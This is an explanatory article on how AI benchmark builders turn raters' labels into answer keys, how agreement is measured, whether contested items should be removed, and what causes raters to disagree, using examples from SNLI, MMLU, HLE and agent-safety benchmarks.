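# Human disagreement in AI benchmarks: whether to keep contested items, and how to measure and score them

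## Answer keys, raters and agreement scores

An AI benchmark is a set of test items, such as questions or short texts, with an answer key that gives one correct answer for each item. Developers run a model on the items and report how often its answers match the key. Some items, such as sums, have answers that can be calculated, but for many the key comes from people. Whether a chatbot's reply is safe, or whether one sentence follows from another, is a matter of judgement, so the benchmark's builders ask several raters (many papers call them annotators) and combine their answers into one. Raters often disagree. Builders have commonly treated this disagreement as a defect and removed the items with the most of it. Researchers increasingly argue that some of this disagreement is information about how people judge. Both positions depend on how builders derive the key from the raters' answers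 and how they measure agreement.

### From several answers to one key

The most common way to produce an answer key is a majority vote. Several raters label an item independently, and the label most of them chose, the majority label, becomes the key, which papers also call the gold label or ground truth. *Wisdom of the LLM Crowd* (2026), which introduces a benchmark of harmful social media posts about US elections, uses the majority of three raters for each post and category. It gives the usual justification that the error rate of the combined label falls exponentially as the number of raters grows. According to *Beyond Seeing Is Believing* (2026), this argument requires individual judgements to be noisy but centred on a true label.

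Majority votes also need a rule for ties. In *Beyond Seeing Is Believing*, ten people judged whether each video was authentic or a deepfake, and a five–five tie counted as authentic. A video that split its viewers evenly therefore had the same label in the analysis as one that all ten judged authentic. Other builders hand disagreements to a more senior person. For *IdeaAMBIG* (2026), a benchmark about gaps in descriptions of research ideas, two graduate-level raters worked separately and a senior annotator decided wherever they differed. When the answers are numbers, such as grades from 0 to 10, builders can average them.

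*Analyzing Dataset Annotation Quality Management in the Wild* (Klie, Eckart de Castilho and Gurevych, 2023) reviews 591 publications that introduced text datasets, which allows an estimate of how common each method is. Among those with several labels per item to combine, 34% reported a majority vote and 14% had a skilled person settle each item. Only two used a statistical model that estimates each rater's reliability and weights the votes accordingly. In 46% of cases, Klie and colleagues could not tell how the builders had arrived at the key.

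All of these methods reduce a label distribution, meaning the share of raters who chose each answer, to a single value. With five raters, a 5–0 vote and a 3–2 vote for the same answer produce the same key, and a model that gives any other answer loses the same mark in both cases. The key leaves out the spread, which is how widely the raters' answers differ, and an item with a wide spread is called contested.

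### Natural language inference

Much of the research on contested items uses one task, natural language inference. The test-taker reads two sentences and decides whether the first implies the second (entailment), contradicts it (contradiction) or does neither (neutral). For example, "Two dogs are running through a field" implies "There are animals outdoors" and contradicts "The pets are sitting on a couch." It neither implies nor contradicts "Some puppies are running to catch a stick", because the dogs may be adults or may be running for another reason.

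These sentences come from the instructions for the Stanford Natural Language Inference corpus (SNLI), which Bowman, Angeli and colleagues introduced in *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference* (2015). Its roughly 570,000 sentence pairs were built from photo captions. Paid online workers read a caption, without seeing the photo, and wrote one new sentence for each of the three labels. For about a tenth of the pairs, four other people then each chose a label, making five votes including the writer's. A label with at least three votes became the key.

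By that rule, 98% of the checked pairs received a key. But the raters were unanimous on only 58.3%, so about two pairs in five have a key that at least one of five people rejected. The 2% without a key have a dash instead of a label, and Bowman and colleagues left them out of their experiments. MultiNLI, a later corpus that covers more kinds of text, used the same procedure, and *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference* (2017) advises against using such pairs in standard evaluations.

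The answer key for one SNLI pair rests on a bare majority. Sentence A describes a smiling woman in a costume who is holding an umbrella, and sentence B describes a happy woman in a fairy costume who is holding one. Three people answered neutral, one entailment and one contradiction, so the key is neutral. Someone might plausibly choose entailment by taking the smile as proof of happiness and not worrying much about the type of costume, but the key records only the neutral label.

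An answer key based on five votes can also change with a new group of raters. For *In the Eye of the Beholder* (2026), Riedler, Orth and colleagues collected five new labels for each of 225 SNLI pairs whose original key was neutral. The raters were unanimous on 105 pairs. They split 4–1 on 68, 3–2 on 39 and 3–1–1 on 9, and no label reached three votes on the other 4. The new majority label was entailment for 31 pairs. Riedler and colleagues had picked the pairs for a comparison between captions and photos, so these proportions may not hold for SNLI as a whole.

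### Raw agreement, kappa and alpha

Benchmark builders usually publish a number to show that their raters agreed well enough for the key to be worth using. The simplest is raw agreement, the share of items to which two raters gave the same label. However, raters can agree often without showing any shared skill. Artstein (2017), in *Inter-annotator Agreement*, gives the example of a search for passages about the renaming of genes, which made up about 200 of the more than 19,000 words and symbols in a text. If two raters each marked 200 words and symbols, with none in common, they would still agree on about 98% of the text because both left most of it unmarked.

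An agreement coefficient corrects for this by comparing the agreement that raters reached with the agreement expected by chance. The best-known one for two raters is Cohen's kappa:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is how often two raters would match if each assigned labels at random, in the same proportions they actually used. The Stanford AIMS Lab's *Reliability*, a textbook chapter on AI measurement, explains kappa as the fraction of the possible agreement beyond chance that the raters achieved. Kappa is 1 when the raters always agree, 0 when they agree as often as chance would predict, and below 0 when they agree less often than that.

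Suppose two raters judge 100 chatbot replies as safe or unsafe, with this result:

| | Rater B: safe | Rater B: unsafe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rater A: safe | 85 | 5 | 90 |
| Rater A: unsafe | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| Total | 90 | 10 | 100 |

Suppose two raters label 100 replies as safe or unsafe. They agree on 85 safe replies and 5 unsafe ones, so raw agreement is 0.90. Each rater says "safe" 90% of the time. By chance they would both say "safe" on 0.90 × 0.90 = 0.81 of the replies and both say "unsafe" on 0.10 × 0.10 = 0.01, which makes chance agreement 0.82. Kappa is then (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or 0.44. This lower score better reflects how the raters handled unsafe replies, which matter most for a safety benchmark. At least one rater called 15 replies unsafe, but both did so for only 5 of them.

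The same ten disagreements would lower kappa far less in a balanced dataset. If the raters had agreed on 45 safe and 45 unsafe replies, chance agreement would be 0.50 and kappa 0.80. The *IdeaAMBIG* raters were in roughly this position, agreeing 92% of the time on real research ideas, with a kappa of 0.84. Skewed datasets are common, though. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) includes four sets of political texts in which fewer than 14% of the labels were positive. Raw agreement was above 85% in all four, but the chance-corrected figure was below 0.45. The paper also warns that with only 100 texts, changing a single label can shift the coefficient considerably. In the original example, kappa would have been 0.52 if rater B had agreed with rater A on one more unsafe reply.

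Krippendorff (2011), in *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability*, defines alpha as one minus the ratio of observed to expected disagreement. It works with any number of raters and with missing answers. It can also count some disagreements as worse than others, so that grades of 2 and 9 are further apart than grades of 8 and 9. Expected disagreement is the probability that two labels drawn at random from everybody's pooled labels differ. The 100 replies have 200 labels, 180 "safe" and 20 "unsafe", which gives a probability of 0.181. The raters differed on 10 of the 100 replies, so alpha is 1 − 0.10/0.181, or 0.447. *Counting on Consensus* (James, 2026), a guide to these measures, describes alpha and Cohen's kappa as equivalent for two raters with no missing answers. The two are very close here, and differ slightly because alpha corrects for sample size.

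With three or more raters, builders often report Fleiss' kappa, which averages agreement over all pairs of raters and, like alpha, estimates chance agreement from the pooled labels. For SNLI it was 0.70 overall. Gwet's AC1 and related coefficients estimate chance agreement differently, to stay steadier when one label dominates. The choice of coefficient can change the score considerably. AC1 for the 100 replies is 0.88, twice the kappa. *Gold vs. Translation* (2026) reports a similar real case, in which three raters were unanimous on 84% of items and AC1 was 0.88, but Fleiss' kappa was 0.25, with a confidence interval that included zero.

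The scales for judging whether an agreement value is good do not match. One widely used scale counts a kappa between 0.41 and 0.60 as "moderate" agreement, while Krippendorff's rule treats labels with an alpha below 0.667 as unreliable. The labels for the 100 replies would therefore show moderate agreement on the first scale but be unreliable under Krippendorff's rule. Klie and colleagues call these boundaries arbitrary and without theoretical foundation. They also found that about half of the publications that reported an agreement value did not interpret it. Artstein and Poesio, in *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics*, say that coefficients that weight disagreements by their size may suit many language tasks better, but are even harder to interpret.

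### A coefficient describes a dataset, not an item

Kappa and alpha correct for chance agreement, which depends on how often raters use each label across the whole dataset. They therefore describe a set of items and don't give a usable figure for a single item. The value can be low even when raters agreed on most items, or high even when they disagreed on some kinds of item.

A small worked example by Lamichhane and Yue (2026), in *TripleGrader*, makes the first half of this plain. TripleGrader is a web tool for grading facts that software has extracted from text, each written as a subject, a predicate and an object. In the example, which uses illustrative scores, three raters grade four such facts from 0 to 10:

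| Item | Grades | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| t1 | 8, 9, 9 | 8.67 |
| t2 | 8, 9, 9 | 8.67 |
| t3 | 3, 9, 10 | 7.33 |
| t4 | 7, 8, 8 | 7.67 |

On three of the four items, the grades differ by at most one point. Yet the tool's coefficient, a version of Fleiss' kappa that weights each disagreement by the square of its size, is −0.32, which is worse than chance. Almost all of the disagreement comes from the other item, t3, where one rater gave a 3 because the extracted fact had lost the obligation stated in the original sentence. The other eleven grades are between 7 and 10, so little disagreement would be expected by chance, and one large split is enough to make the coefficient negative. Even without t3, the coefficient for the remaining nine grades is only 0.25, because the three items are so alike that a one-point difference between raters is nearly as large as the differences between items.

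The mean scores also reveal little about disagreement. The means of t3 and t4 are a third of a point apart, although the raters nearly agreed on one item and were seven points apart on the other. Lamichhane and Yue therefore send items back for discussion based on each item's scores and spread, and do not use kappa to decide which items enter the benchmark.

Artstein describes the opposite problem, where a respectable overall coefficient hides low agreement in part of the data. Four raters judged on a five-point scale how coherent a conversational character's replies were, and alpha was 0.786. The character answered directly when it was confident that it had understood a question and changed the subject when it was not. Alpha was 0.794 for the direct answers but only 0.097, barely above chance, for the evasive replies, which made up about half of the data. The raters could tell that evasions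 were generally less coherent than answers, which kept the overall figure high, but they could not reliably tell a better evasion from a worse one. Artstein recommends calculating separate coefficients for the different parts of a dataset. Finding the individual items on which people disagree requires a per-item measure, such as the entropy of the label distribution.

### Human label variation

High agreement does not establish that an answer key is correct, since raters can share a misunderstanding of the instructions. Low agreement is also ambiguous, because some disagreement comes from carelessness or a misread question and some from raters who understood the item and gave different but defensible answers.

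In *The “Problem” of Human Label Variation*, Plank (2022) proposes the term "human label variation" for the second kind. She defines it as plausible variation in annotation, which excludes errors such as slips of attention. She prefers "variation" because "disagreement" suggests that the competing views cannot all be right. Plank accepts a single answer key for questions on which people overwhelmingly agree, such as whether a picture contains a bird, but objects to assuming one for questions such as whether a comment is toxic. *Rethinking Ground Truth* (2026) argues that combining labels for such tasks can build the majority's perspective into both the training and the evaluation of models.

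Riedler and colleagues use the term more loosely, for any item that several raters label differently, which leaves open whether some of the labels are mistakes. Their raters also reported how sure they were on a scale from 1 to 6. Average confidence was 5.39 on SNLI pairs with a unanimous vote and 4.67 on those that split 3–2, so raters who disagreed were mostly not guessing. But confident people can be wrong, and no agreement coefficient separates mistakes from reasonable differences of opinion. In the safety example, kappa would be 0.44 whether the ten replies that divided the raters were all slips or all cases on which reasonable people differ.

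## Why benchmark builders remove contested items

When raters split on an item, the builder can keep it, ask a more senior person to settle the answer, or discard it. Rules for discarding items differ mostly in how much agreement an item needs to be kept.

### Filtering rules in practice

The mildest rule for removing contested items, which Bowman and colleagues used for SNLI, drops an item only when no answer has a majority. GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level questions in biology, physics and chemistry, is much stricter. *ExpHarness* (2026) reports that it keeps only questions that both expert validators answered correctly and most non-expert validators got wrong.

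Other builders leave the decision to reviewers. *LaoBench* (Gao, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) contains more than 17,000 items in Lao. Experts checked the multiple-choice questions and removed ambiguous or underspecified ones. Any item that failed a check for facts, fluency or cultural fit was revised or removed. Human experts then scored at least 97% in every subject. The review probably contributed to this by removing questions on which a competent reader might disagree with the answer key.

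*AURA-Eval* (Shang, Androna and colleagues, 2026) gives a fuller account of what happened to disputed items. The benchmark tests how AI agents act when a task carries a risk, such as when a user asks an agent to switch off a list of household devices that includes the refrigerator and a security camera. AI models, called model graders, label each agent's response in place of people. To check the graders, Shang and colleagues sampled 251 items and had three people label each one. Each item was an agent's reasoning or action in one scenario.

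Shang and colleagues dropped eight of the 251 items. Four had ambiguous scenarios with no clear request from the user, and the other four had several defensible labels. They also removed the ambiguous scenarios, and others with the same problem, from the benchmark itself, which has 1,249 items.

Disagreement alone did not lead to removal. On 11 of the 243 remaining items, the three raters chose three different labels, and reviewers assigned a final one. The published agreement figures leave out the eight dropped items, but this makes little difference. Raw agreement was 0.77 and would have been 0.75 even if no two raters had agreed on any of the eight. Shang and colleagues also exclude from the main results any response on which the model graders reach no majority.

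Builders also remove items after publication. Humanity's Last Exam collects very difficult questions from nearly 1,000 specialists. According to Scale Labs, a question went to human reviewers only if several leading models had failed it or, for multiple-choice questions, had done no better than chance. The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong* reports that the reviewers spent only a few minutes on each question. The research organisation FutureHouse later judged about 29% of the chemistry and biology answers incorrect or misleading and released a smaller, vetted set. In their own review, the benchmark's makers estimated expert disagreement in biology, chemistry and health at about 18%.

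HLE-Diamond is a newer selection of 1,000 HLE questions. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* lists 500 reasoning and 500 knowledge questions, but that split is not evidence that reviewers' disagreement decided which questions were included.

### The argument for removal

The argument for removing contested items has four premises:

- A model's score means little unless the answer key is correct.
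- Disagreement about an item often indicates a faulty key.
- Faulty keys can put models in the wrong order.
- More raters, or better ones, cost money.

Removal is then the cheapest repair. Each premise has some support, but the evidence for some is much better than for others.

### Why scores need a correct key

The need for a correct answer key is clearest when models are close to a perfect score. By early 2025, leading models were getting about 95% on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems. Developers widely regarded such benchmarks as solved and attributed the remaining errors to bad items. *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues, 2025) checked whether bad items did explain those errors.

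The "platinum" benchmarks are designed so that a perfect score should be possible. Their builders gave several leading models 3,662 items from fifteen older benchmarks. In fourteen of those benchmarks, they inspected by hand every item that at least one model got wrong. In the other, a set of questions about images, they relabelled everything. They corrected the answer key where only the key was wrong and removed questions that were themselves at fault, which left 3,000 items. One faulty problem began with ten stalls of cows and later referred to "the twenty stalls". Another asked whether a baby had socks on, when the photo gave no way to tell.

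The effect of cleaning varied widely. These three benchmarks show the range:

| Benchmark | Items at start | Removed | Key corrected | Average errors per model, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVAMP (simple arithmetic problems) | 300 | 27 | 3 | 18.8 | 4.3 |
| GSM8K (grade-school maths) | 300 | 26 | 1 | 10.1 | 5.2 |
| Winograd (what a pronoun refers to) | 200 | 5 | 0 | 16.6 | 15.0 |

In eight of the fourteen benchmarks that allowed a comparison, faulty items accounted for more than half of the models' errors. But nearly every model still made mistakes on most of the cleaned benchmarks. In one Winograd item, stirring coffee with a pen was a bad idea because "it got full of ink", and most of the models tested wrongly took "it" to mean the pen. Before the cleaning, an evaluator could not tell from the score alone how many errors were real failures like this one and how many came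 from faulty items.

This strongly supports having correct keys, but a correct key can contain more than one answer. For a question about an actress, one of the original keys was "Salma Hayek Pinault", and Vendrow and colleagues added "Salma Hayek". On the reading benchmarks, they listed every valid answer they could find and removed a question only when too many answers might be valid.

### Whether disagreement indicates a faulty key

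The best evidence that disagreement can expose faulty answer keys comes from MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding), a multiple-choice benchmark covering 57 subjects. In a December 2026 preprint, Liang Yue and Eric Vance of the University of Colorado Boulder compared the answers of twelve models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI on 5,406 MMLU questions. According to EconoTimes' *Preprint Finds 63 Incorrect MMLU Answer Keys Among 69 Disputed Questions* (2026), all twelve models gave the same answer on 69 questions where the key gave a different one. The key was wrong on 63 of them, and the other six are unresolved. The models' shared answer was right on 61 of the 63.

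One question asks what happens to US net exports and GDP when someone imports a Chinese-made entertainment system. According to the answer key, both fall. All twelve models answered that net exports fall and GDP stays the same, which is right because the purchase adds as much to consumption as it takes from net exports.

The disagreement on these 69 questions was between models' answers and the answer key, not between people. Economists would probably agree on the answer to the question about the imported entertainment system, so a filter that removes items on which raters disagree could have kept it even though its key was wrong.

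Looking for keys that models unanimously disagree with also misses many faulty ones. Experts had already corrected 85 of the compared keys for MMLU-Redux, a rechecked portion of MMLU, but the twelve models had unanimously disagreed with only 34 of those 85 original keys. The check by Vendrow and colleagues likewise misses a bad item whenever every model's answer matches the key.

On other benchmarks, it is less clear what unanimous disagreement with the key means. *Unanimously Wrong* (2026) compares eight answers to each of many medical questions. When all eight agreed, they contradicted the key 13% to 22% of the time on three benchmarks, and 79% of the time on a harder one, MedXpertQA. If every such case were a faulty key, nearly a quarter of MedXpertQA's keys would be wrong. *Truncated Reasoning Under a Budget* (2026) gives another possible explanation, that models share gaps in knowledge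 or misread a question in the same way. It reports a hand check of three suspect questions that had passed GPQA-Diamond's strict expert filter. Only one had independent evidence that its key was wrong. Another was ambiguous, and the third repeated one of its wrong options.

*Auditing VLM Benchmarks from Existing Evaluation Runs* (2026) found that when two models both disagreed with the answer key on MMStar, a benchmark of questions about images, they chose the same option 64% to 74% of the time. The rate was 26% to 27% when their answers were shuffled between questions. The higher rate could come from a weakness the models share or from errors in the key.

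An audit in *From Small to Large* (2026) sorts suspect items by what is wrong with them. Claude Opus 5.5 judged the keys of 612 medical questions without seeing how other models had answered. A second reviewer, under instructions to defend the published key, then re-examined every objection. These are the objections that survived:

| Verdict on the question | All twelve models missed it (107) | The four leading models disagreed (445) | All twelve solved it (60) |
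|---|---|---|---|
| Key is wrong | 18 | 4 | 0 |
| Key is outdated | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Another answer is equally defensible | 22 | 15 | 0 |
| Question is ambiguous or flawed | 24 | 39 | 0 |

The audit relied on models, so the individual verdicts are uncertain, but the pattern is clear. Objections survived for 61% of the questions that every model missed and for none of the sampled questions that every model solved. This suggests that HLE's entry rule, which admits only questions that leading models get wrong, risks favouring bad questions as well as hard ones. Disagreement was a good sign that an item was flawed, but usually not that its key was wrong. Of the 125 surviving objections, only 22 were about a wrong key, while 100 concerned an unclear question or a second defensible answer.

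All of this evidence concerns models that disagree with an answer key or with each other. It offers less support for the more common practice of removing items because human raters disagree about them. The eight items that Shang and colleagues dropped are a small but more direct test. None had a wrong key. Four had an unclear scenario, and four had several defensible labels.

### How much faulty keys change rankings

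Faulty answer keys lower scores, but they change the order of models only if some models match the faulty keys more often than others. Suppose a benchmark has 1,000 items, 50 of which have faulty keys. Model A answers 92% of the 950 sound items correctly and model B answers 90%, so A leads by 19 items. To overtake A, B would have to match at least 20 more of the faulty keys than A does, perhaps by luck or because the keys were in its training data. If A led by only 0.2 percentage points on the sound items, or about two items, B could overtake it by matching three more faulty keys.

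Published results are consistent with this. *Are We Done with MMLU?* (2024), which introduced MMLU-Redux, estimates that 6.49% of MMLU questions contain an error and finds that correcting the errors changed the ranking of models on several subjects. In the medical audit, removing all 125 suspect questions raised every model's accuracy by two to three percentage points, but the order of the twelve models changed only in that two models previously tied at 86.83% separated by about a third of a point. *Truncated Reasoning Under a Budget* reports a similarly small effect from removing 140 suspect questions, with the average gap between the two methods it compares changing from 4.1 to 4.4 points.

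*OpenTWBench (Open Taiwan Benchmark)* (2026), which uses questions from Taiwanese exams, treats inconsistent answer keys as a limit on precision. Its keys agree across exam years 99.91% of the time, so they disagree about one time in 1,000. A smaller difference between two models' scores may reflect the key rather than the models. Faulty keys therefore matter most when models are nearly tied, or when an evaluator wants to know whether a model makes any mistakes.

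### Whether removal is the cheapest repair

MMLU has more than 14,000 questions, many of which need a specialist to check, and researchers at the Stanford AI Lab call manual checking of modern benchmarks "prohibitively expensive". They add that some errors come from the grading. Software that accepts only "4" marks "$4.00" wrong, and a reviewer has to read the models' answers to notice. But models can now narrow the search, as they did for Yue and Vance, so people need to examine only a small part of a benchmark.

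Once someone has established that an item's key is wrong, correcting it takes little more work than deleting the question, and the benchmark keeps the item. In 61 of the 63 MMLU cases, all twelve models had already chosen the right answer. However, corrections can introduce new errors. When Vendrow and colleagues compared 100 of their maths labels with MMLU-Redux, they found one case where an expert had accidentally replaced a correct answer with a wrong one.

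Removal makes more sense when the question itself is defective. One MMLU maths problem referred to a curve but left out its equations, so repairing it would have meant writing a new problem. Such defects were far more common than wrong answer keys in the platinum project, where Vendrow and colleagues removed 310 items and corrected the keys of 26, not counting image questions.

Removal is also reasonable for a builder who can't inspect the disputed items. Deleting all 69 disputed MMLU questions would have removed 63 with wrong answer keys and at most six sound ones. The same policy would have been much more wasteful on the medical questions, because only 60 of the 445 on which the leading models disagreed had a problem that was confirmed on review.

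### Items with several defensible answers

The argument for removing contested items holds when the answer key is wrong or the question is broken, but it is much weaker when people understand the question and can reasonably answer it in more than one way.

*The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) reports a close review of 99 physics questions in HLE, which found 16 with a reference answer that was incorrect or physically impossible. Other questions had more than one defensible answer. One uses Basquin's law, which relates the stress on a material to the number of loading cycles it survives. To answer it, a model must choose a maximum number of cycles. The reference answer uses ten million, but one million is equally standard. A model that chooses one million is marked wrong even if its reasoning is sound.

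The answer in the key is acceptable here, but it should not be the only one accepted. The builder could accept both answers or reword the question to specify the number of cycles. Deleting the question would also prevent the unfair mark, but the benchmark would lose a usable test of physics.

Rewording an item helps less when people disagree because their judgements differ. In Plank's example, two people may understand a comment perfectly well and still disagree about whether it is toxic. More precise instructions could make their answers match, but only by deciding the matter for them. If the benchmark is supposed to measure how well a model reflects human judgement, removing the item takes away part of what it should measure. Even if a score needs a correct key, that does not justify removing the item, because the key might contain several answers. Builders therefore need a way to tell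 errors from legitimate variation before they filter items.

Benchmark builders sometimes have a practical reason to drop contested items. Shang and colleagues measured how often model graders chose the same label as people, and they left out items with several acceptable labels because these have no single label to match. Their accuracy figures therefore don't cover such items.

### How filtering changes the mix of items

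A filter rarely removes the same share of every kind of item. In the platinum project, three sets of software-generated logic puzzles lost 9 of their 600 items, while three reading benchmarks, where many questions were open-ended, lost 193 of 750. Uneven removal across the project raised the share of maths questions from 36% to 41% and lowered the share of questions about images from 16% to 8%.

The image questions came from VQA v2.0, which has ten human labels for each question and scores a model's answer by how well it overlaps with them. Vendrow and colleagues replaced the ten labels with one and used only yes/no questions, because open-ended ones are more likely to be ambiguous. They also worked with pairs of images and rejected both if either was ambiguous, which also removed some clear images. Of 600 questions, 248 remained. The cleaned set is a better test of whether a model can answer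 clear yes/no questions about a picture, but it no longer covers open-ended questions or pictures that people interpret differently.

A stricter filter would also have changed the balance of the AURA-Eval sample. Its 243 items are split almost equally among three kinds of judgement. Raters were unanimous on 50% of the items about whether an agent had recognised a risk, 70% of those about what type of action it took, and 83% of those about whether the action was safe. If Shang and colleagues had kept only the unanimous items, the share about recognising risk would have fallen from 34% to 25%, and the share about safety would have risen from 35% to 42%.

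Keeping only the items where all five model graders agreed would also have made the graders look much more accurate. On the 226 items where the graders had a most common label, that label matched the human label 76.5% of the time. On the 86 items where all five agreed, it matched 97.7% of the time.

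## Error, ambiguity, vagueness and difference of opinion

One useful way to tell errors from legitimate variation is to ask what would make a disagreement disappear.

### Five causes of disagreement

A slip is an answer that the rater would withdraw on a second look. For example, in *VariErr NLI* (Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues, 2024), a rater labelled a sentence pair about Jesuits in Asia as entailment, with the reason "Both premise and hypothesis suggest that the speaker does not understand." Neither sentence mentions a speaker, so the reason probably belonged to another item. The rater rejected the label when they saw it again at least a month later.

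Raters can avoid slips by paying more attention. *Beyond Consensus* (Xu and Jurgens, 2026), a survey of more than 120 works, cites a finding that raters were inconsistent about 25% of the time across four language tasks. Some of this inconsistency is probably not carelessness, because a rater who finds two answers equally good may pick a different one each time.

A rater who lacks the relevant knowledge gives the same wrong answer each time. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (Chew, Eckman and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with the claim that vitamin D deficiency can increase the risk of bone fractures. A rater with medical expertise labels the claim true twice, and another rater labels it false twice. Asking the second rater again would not correct the error, but medical expertise would.

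An item is ambiguous when it has more than one reading, and the answer may depend on the reading. *A Framework for Evaluating LLMs Under Task Indeterminacy* (Guerdan, Wallach and colleagues, 2024) uses the example of whether "William is such a Cheesehead!" is derogatory. An American may take "Cheesehead" as a fond name for a Green Bay Packers football fan and answer no. A Dutch rater may know it as a slur from the Second World War and answer yes. Context, such as who was speaking and where, would show which meaning was intended.

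Vagueness means that raters understand the item, but the boundary between the answers is not fixed. For example, raters may disagree about how much harm makes a television programme violent. A sharper definition can end this kind of disagreement, but sometimes it produces classifications that few people would share. Kraus and Kroll (2025), in *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment*, recount a UCLA study that sought and achieved high agreement on television violence, but put *America's Funniest Home Videos* in the same category as the action series *Walker, Texas Ranger*.

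Differences in values or tastes remain even when raters share the facts and the context and interpret the item the same way. Chew and colleagues imagine two people who disagree about whether "You're being ridiculous" is offensive, and who both stand by their answers later. Nothing in the item would lead them to agree. A sharper definition of "offensive" would only decide the answer for them, as in Plank's example of a toxic comment. Vagueness and difference of values therefore overlap whenever the undefined word expresses a value judgement.

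### One sentence pair under each cause

Raters can disagree about a single item for several of these reasons. *Investigating Reasons for Disagreement in Natural Language Inference* (Jiang and de Marneffe, 2022) discusses a pair of sentences, the first taken from a conversation. The speaker complains that a place is not large enough, and recalls that "they squeezed about forty thousand people in there" when Ryan struck out his five thousandth player. The second sentence is "It doesn't hold many people." Three of five raters chose entailment and two chose contradiction.

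| Cause | How it could divide raters | What would end the disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| Slip | One rater overlooks "doesn't" and picks the opposite label | A second look |
| Missing knowledge | One rater doesn't realise that the place is a baseball stadium | Knowing the sport |
| Ambiguity | "Many" could mean many for a stadium or many people in one place | The rest of the conversation |
| Vagueness | Both raters compare the place with other stadiums, but differ on where "many" begins | A number that counts as "many" |
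| Values or tastes | Hardly applies, unless the second sentence were "It is too small to be a good stadium" | Nothing |

Jiang and de Marneffe attribute the disagreement to the word "many". They put words with several meanings and words with an unstated standard of comparison in one category because they found the two hard to tell apart. The votes do not help identify the cause either, since any of the first four causes could produce a 3–2 split.

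### Valid answers and rating error

Guerdan and colleagues' 2024 framework distinguishes the answers an item allows from the answers raters give. An item's valid response set contains every answer that is correct under at least one reasonable interpretation. For the "Cheesehead" question, the set contains both yes and no. An item with more than one valid answer is indeterminate, which can result from either ambiguity or vagueness. Rating error is a separate source of variation and can put an invalid answer into the answer key.

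This leads to two definitions of a model's performance:

usual score = probability that the model's answer equals the answer key

true performance = probability that the model's answer is in the valid response set

If the key always holds a valid answer, any answer that matches it is valid. The usual score then cannot be higher than the true performance, and is lower whenever the model gives a valid answer that the key leaves out. In simulations by Guerdan and colleagues, the gap between the usual score and true performance grew with the share of indeterminate items. If there are rating errors, the usual score can also be too high, because a model can get credit for matching a wrong key.

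An evaluator who does not know which answers to each item are valid can still put limits on a model's true score. Suppose a model matches the key on 70 of 100 items, and checks on a sample suggest that 20 of the 100 are indeterminate. If the keys contain no errors, the true score is between 70 and 90, because up to 20 of the model's 30 apparent mistakes could be valid answers. If the evaluator also knows which items are indeterminate, and only 8 of the apparent mistakes fall on them, the range narrows to between 70 and 78. On yes/no questions the true score would be exactly 78, since both answers to an indeterminate item are valid.

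The narrower range depends on identifying the indeterminate items. Guerdan and colleagues suggest treating items as indeterminate when rater agreement falls below some threshold. This is practical, but it would misclassify a clear item that several raters got wrong, and an ambiguous item that all raters happened to read the same way.

A benchmark can be poor even when every item has one right answer. For example, the instructions might define a comment as derogatory whenever it contains a word from a fixed list. This rule determines every label, but if the list is badly chosen, the score is misleading.

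Asking each rater for one answer also hides whether raters disagree or find more than one answer reasonable. Suppose 60 of 100 people answer yes and 40 answer no. Perhaps 60 consider only yes reasonable and 40 consider only no reasonable, or perhaps all 100 consider both reasonable and had to pick one. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, prove that single choices cannot generally distinguish these cases, even when nobody makes a mistake. To distinguish them, the builder has to let raters select every answer they find reasonable, or add an option such as "maybe" with instructions to use it when both answers are reasonable.

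### Reasons for disagreement in natural language inference

Jiang and de Marneffe looked for causes of disagreement in 450 sentence pairs from ChaosNLI, which has labels from 100 people for each pair, and in 60 pairs from MultiNLI on which no label had a majority. They identified ten sources of disagreement in three classes. Some sentences in the examples below are shortened.

| Class | Source | First sentence | Second sentence |
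|---|---|---|---|
| Uncertain meaning | Word meaning | Technological advances come in waves | Advances in electronics come in waves |
| | Implied meaning | Some of the most authentic papyrus is sold in one village | Only that village sells authentic papyrus |
| | Presupposition | What changed? | Nothing changed |
| | Probable inference | Sir James nodded when someone called it absurd | Sir James thinks it's absurd |
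| | Typos and fragments | profit rather | Our profit has not been good |
| Loose instructions | Who or what is meant | Nur Jahan's father was prime minister | Her husband was prime minister |
| | Time | They cannot restrict a product's release date after issue | They cannot restrict the release date |
| | Questions | How did you get it? | How did you get your hands on this object? |
| Rater behaviour | Small additions | 58% of the beds are empty | 58% of the beds are empty, said the report |
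| | Shared wording | It sounds convincing when the townsfolk say it | The townsfolk think it sounds convincing |

Probable inferences were the most common source of disagreement, found in 165 of the ChaosNLI pairs, followed by word meaning in 124 and uncertainty about who or what is meant in 75. A pair could have several sources. Sorting the pairs also took judgement, and two people with graduate training in linguistics reached a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.69 on the categories, just above the 0.667 he set as the minimum for tentative conclusions.

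People sometimes agree on an item even when it has a possible cause of disagreement. On 18% of the pairs with an uncertain word meaning, at least 80 of the 100 people chose the same label. On one such pair, 82 accepted that a statement about technological advances also covers electronics. A filter based on agreement would keep this pair, although it has the same kind of uncertainty as many pairs the filter removes.

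Jiang and de Marneffe also argue that the same label distribution can arise in two ways. In the pair about Sir James, 63 people chose entailment and 35 chose neutral. One possibility is that everyone made the same uncertain inference, that a nod probably means agreement, and then had to choose a label. The 63% could then represent how likely an individual reader thinks it is that Sir James agrees.

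Other pairs support several definite inferences. In one pair, the first sentence calls it unfortunate that magnet schools, which draw pupils from a wide area, began to undo desegregation in Charlotte. The second says that desegregation was ending "thanks to the magnet schools". Readers who look only at the events will choose entailment, while those who notice that the first sentence expresses regret and the second seems to express approval will choose contradiction. The split was 81 for entailment, 6 for neutral and 13 for contradiction, but there is no reason to think any reader was 81% sure of entailment.

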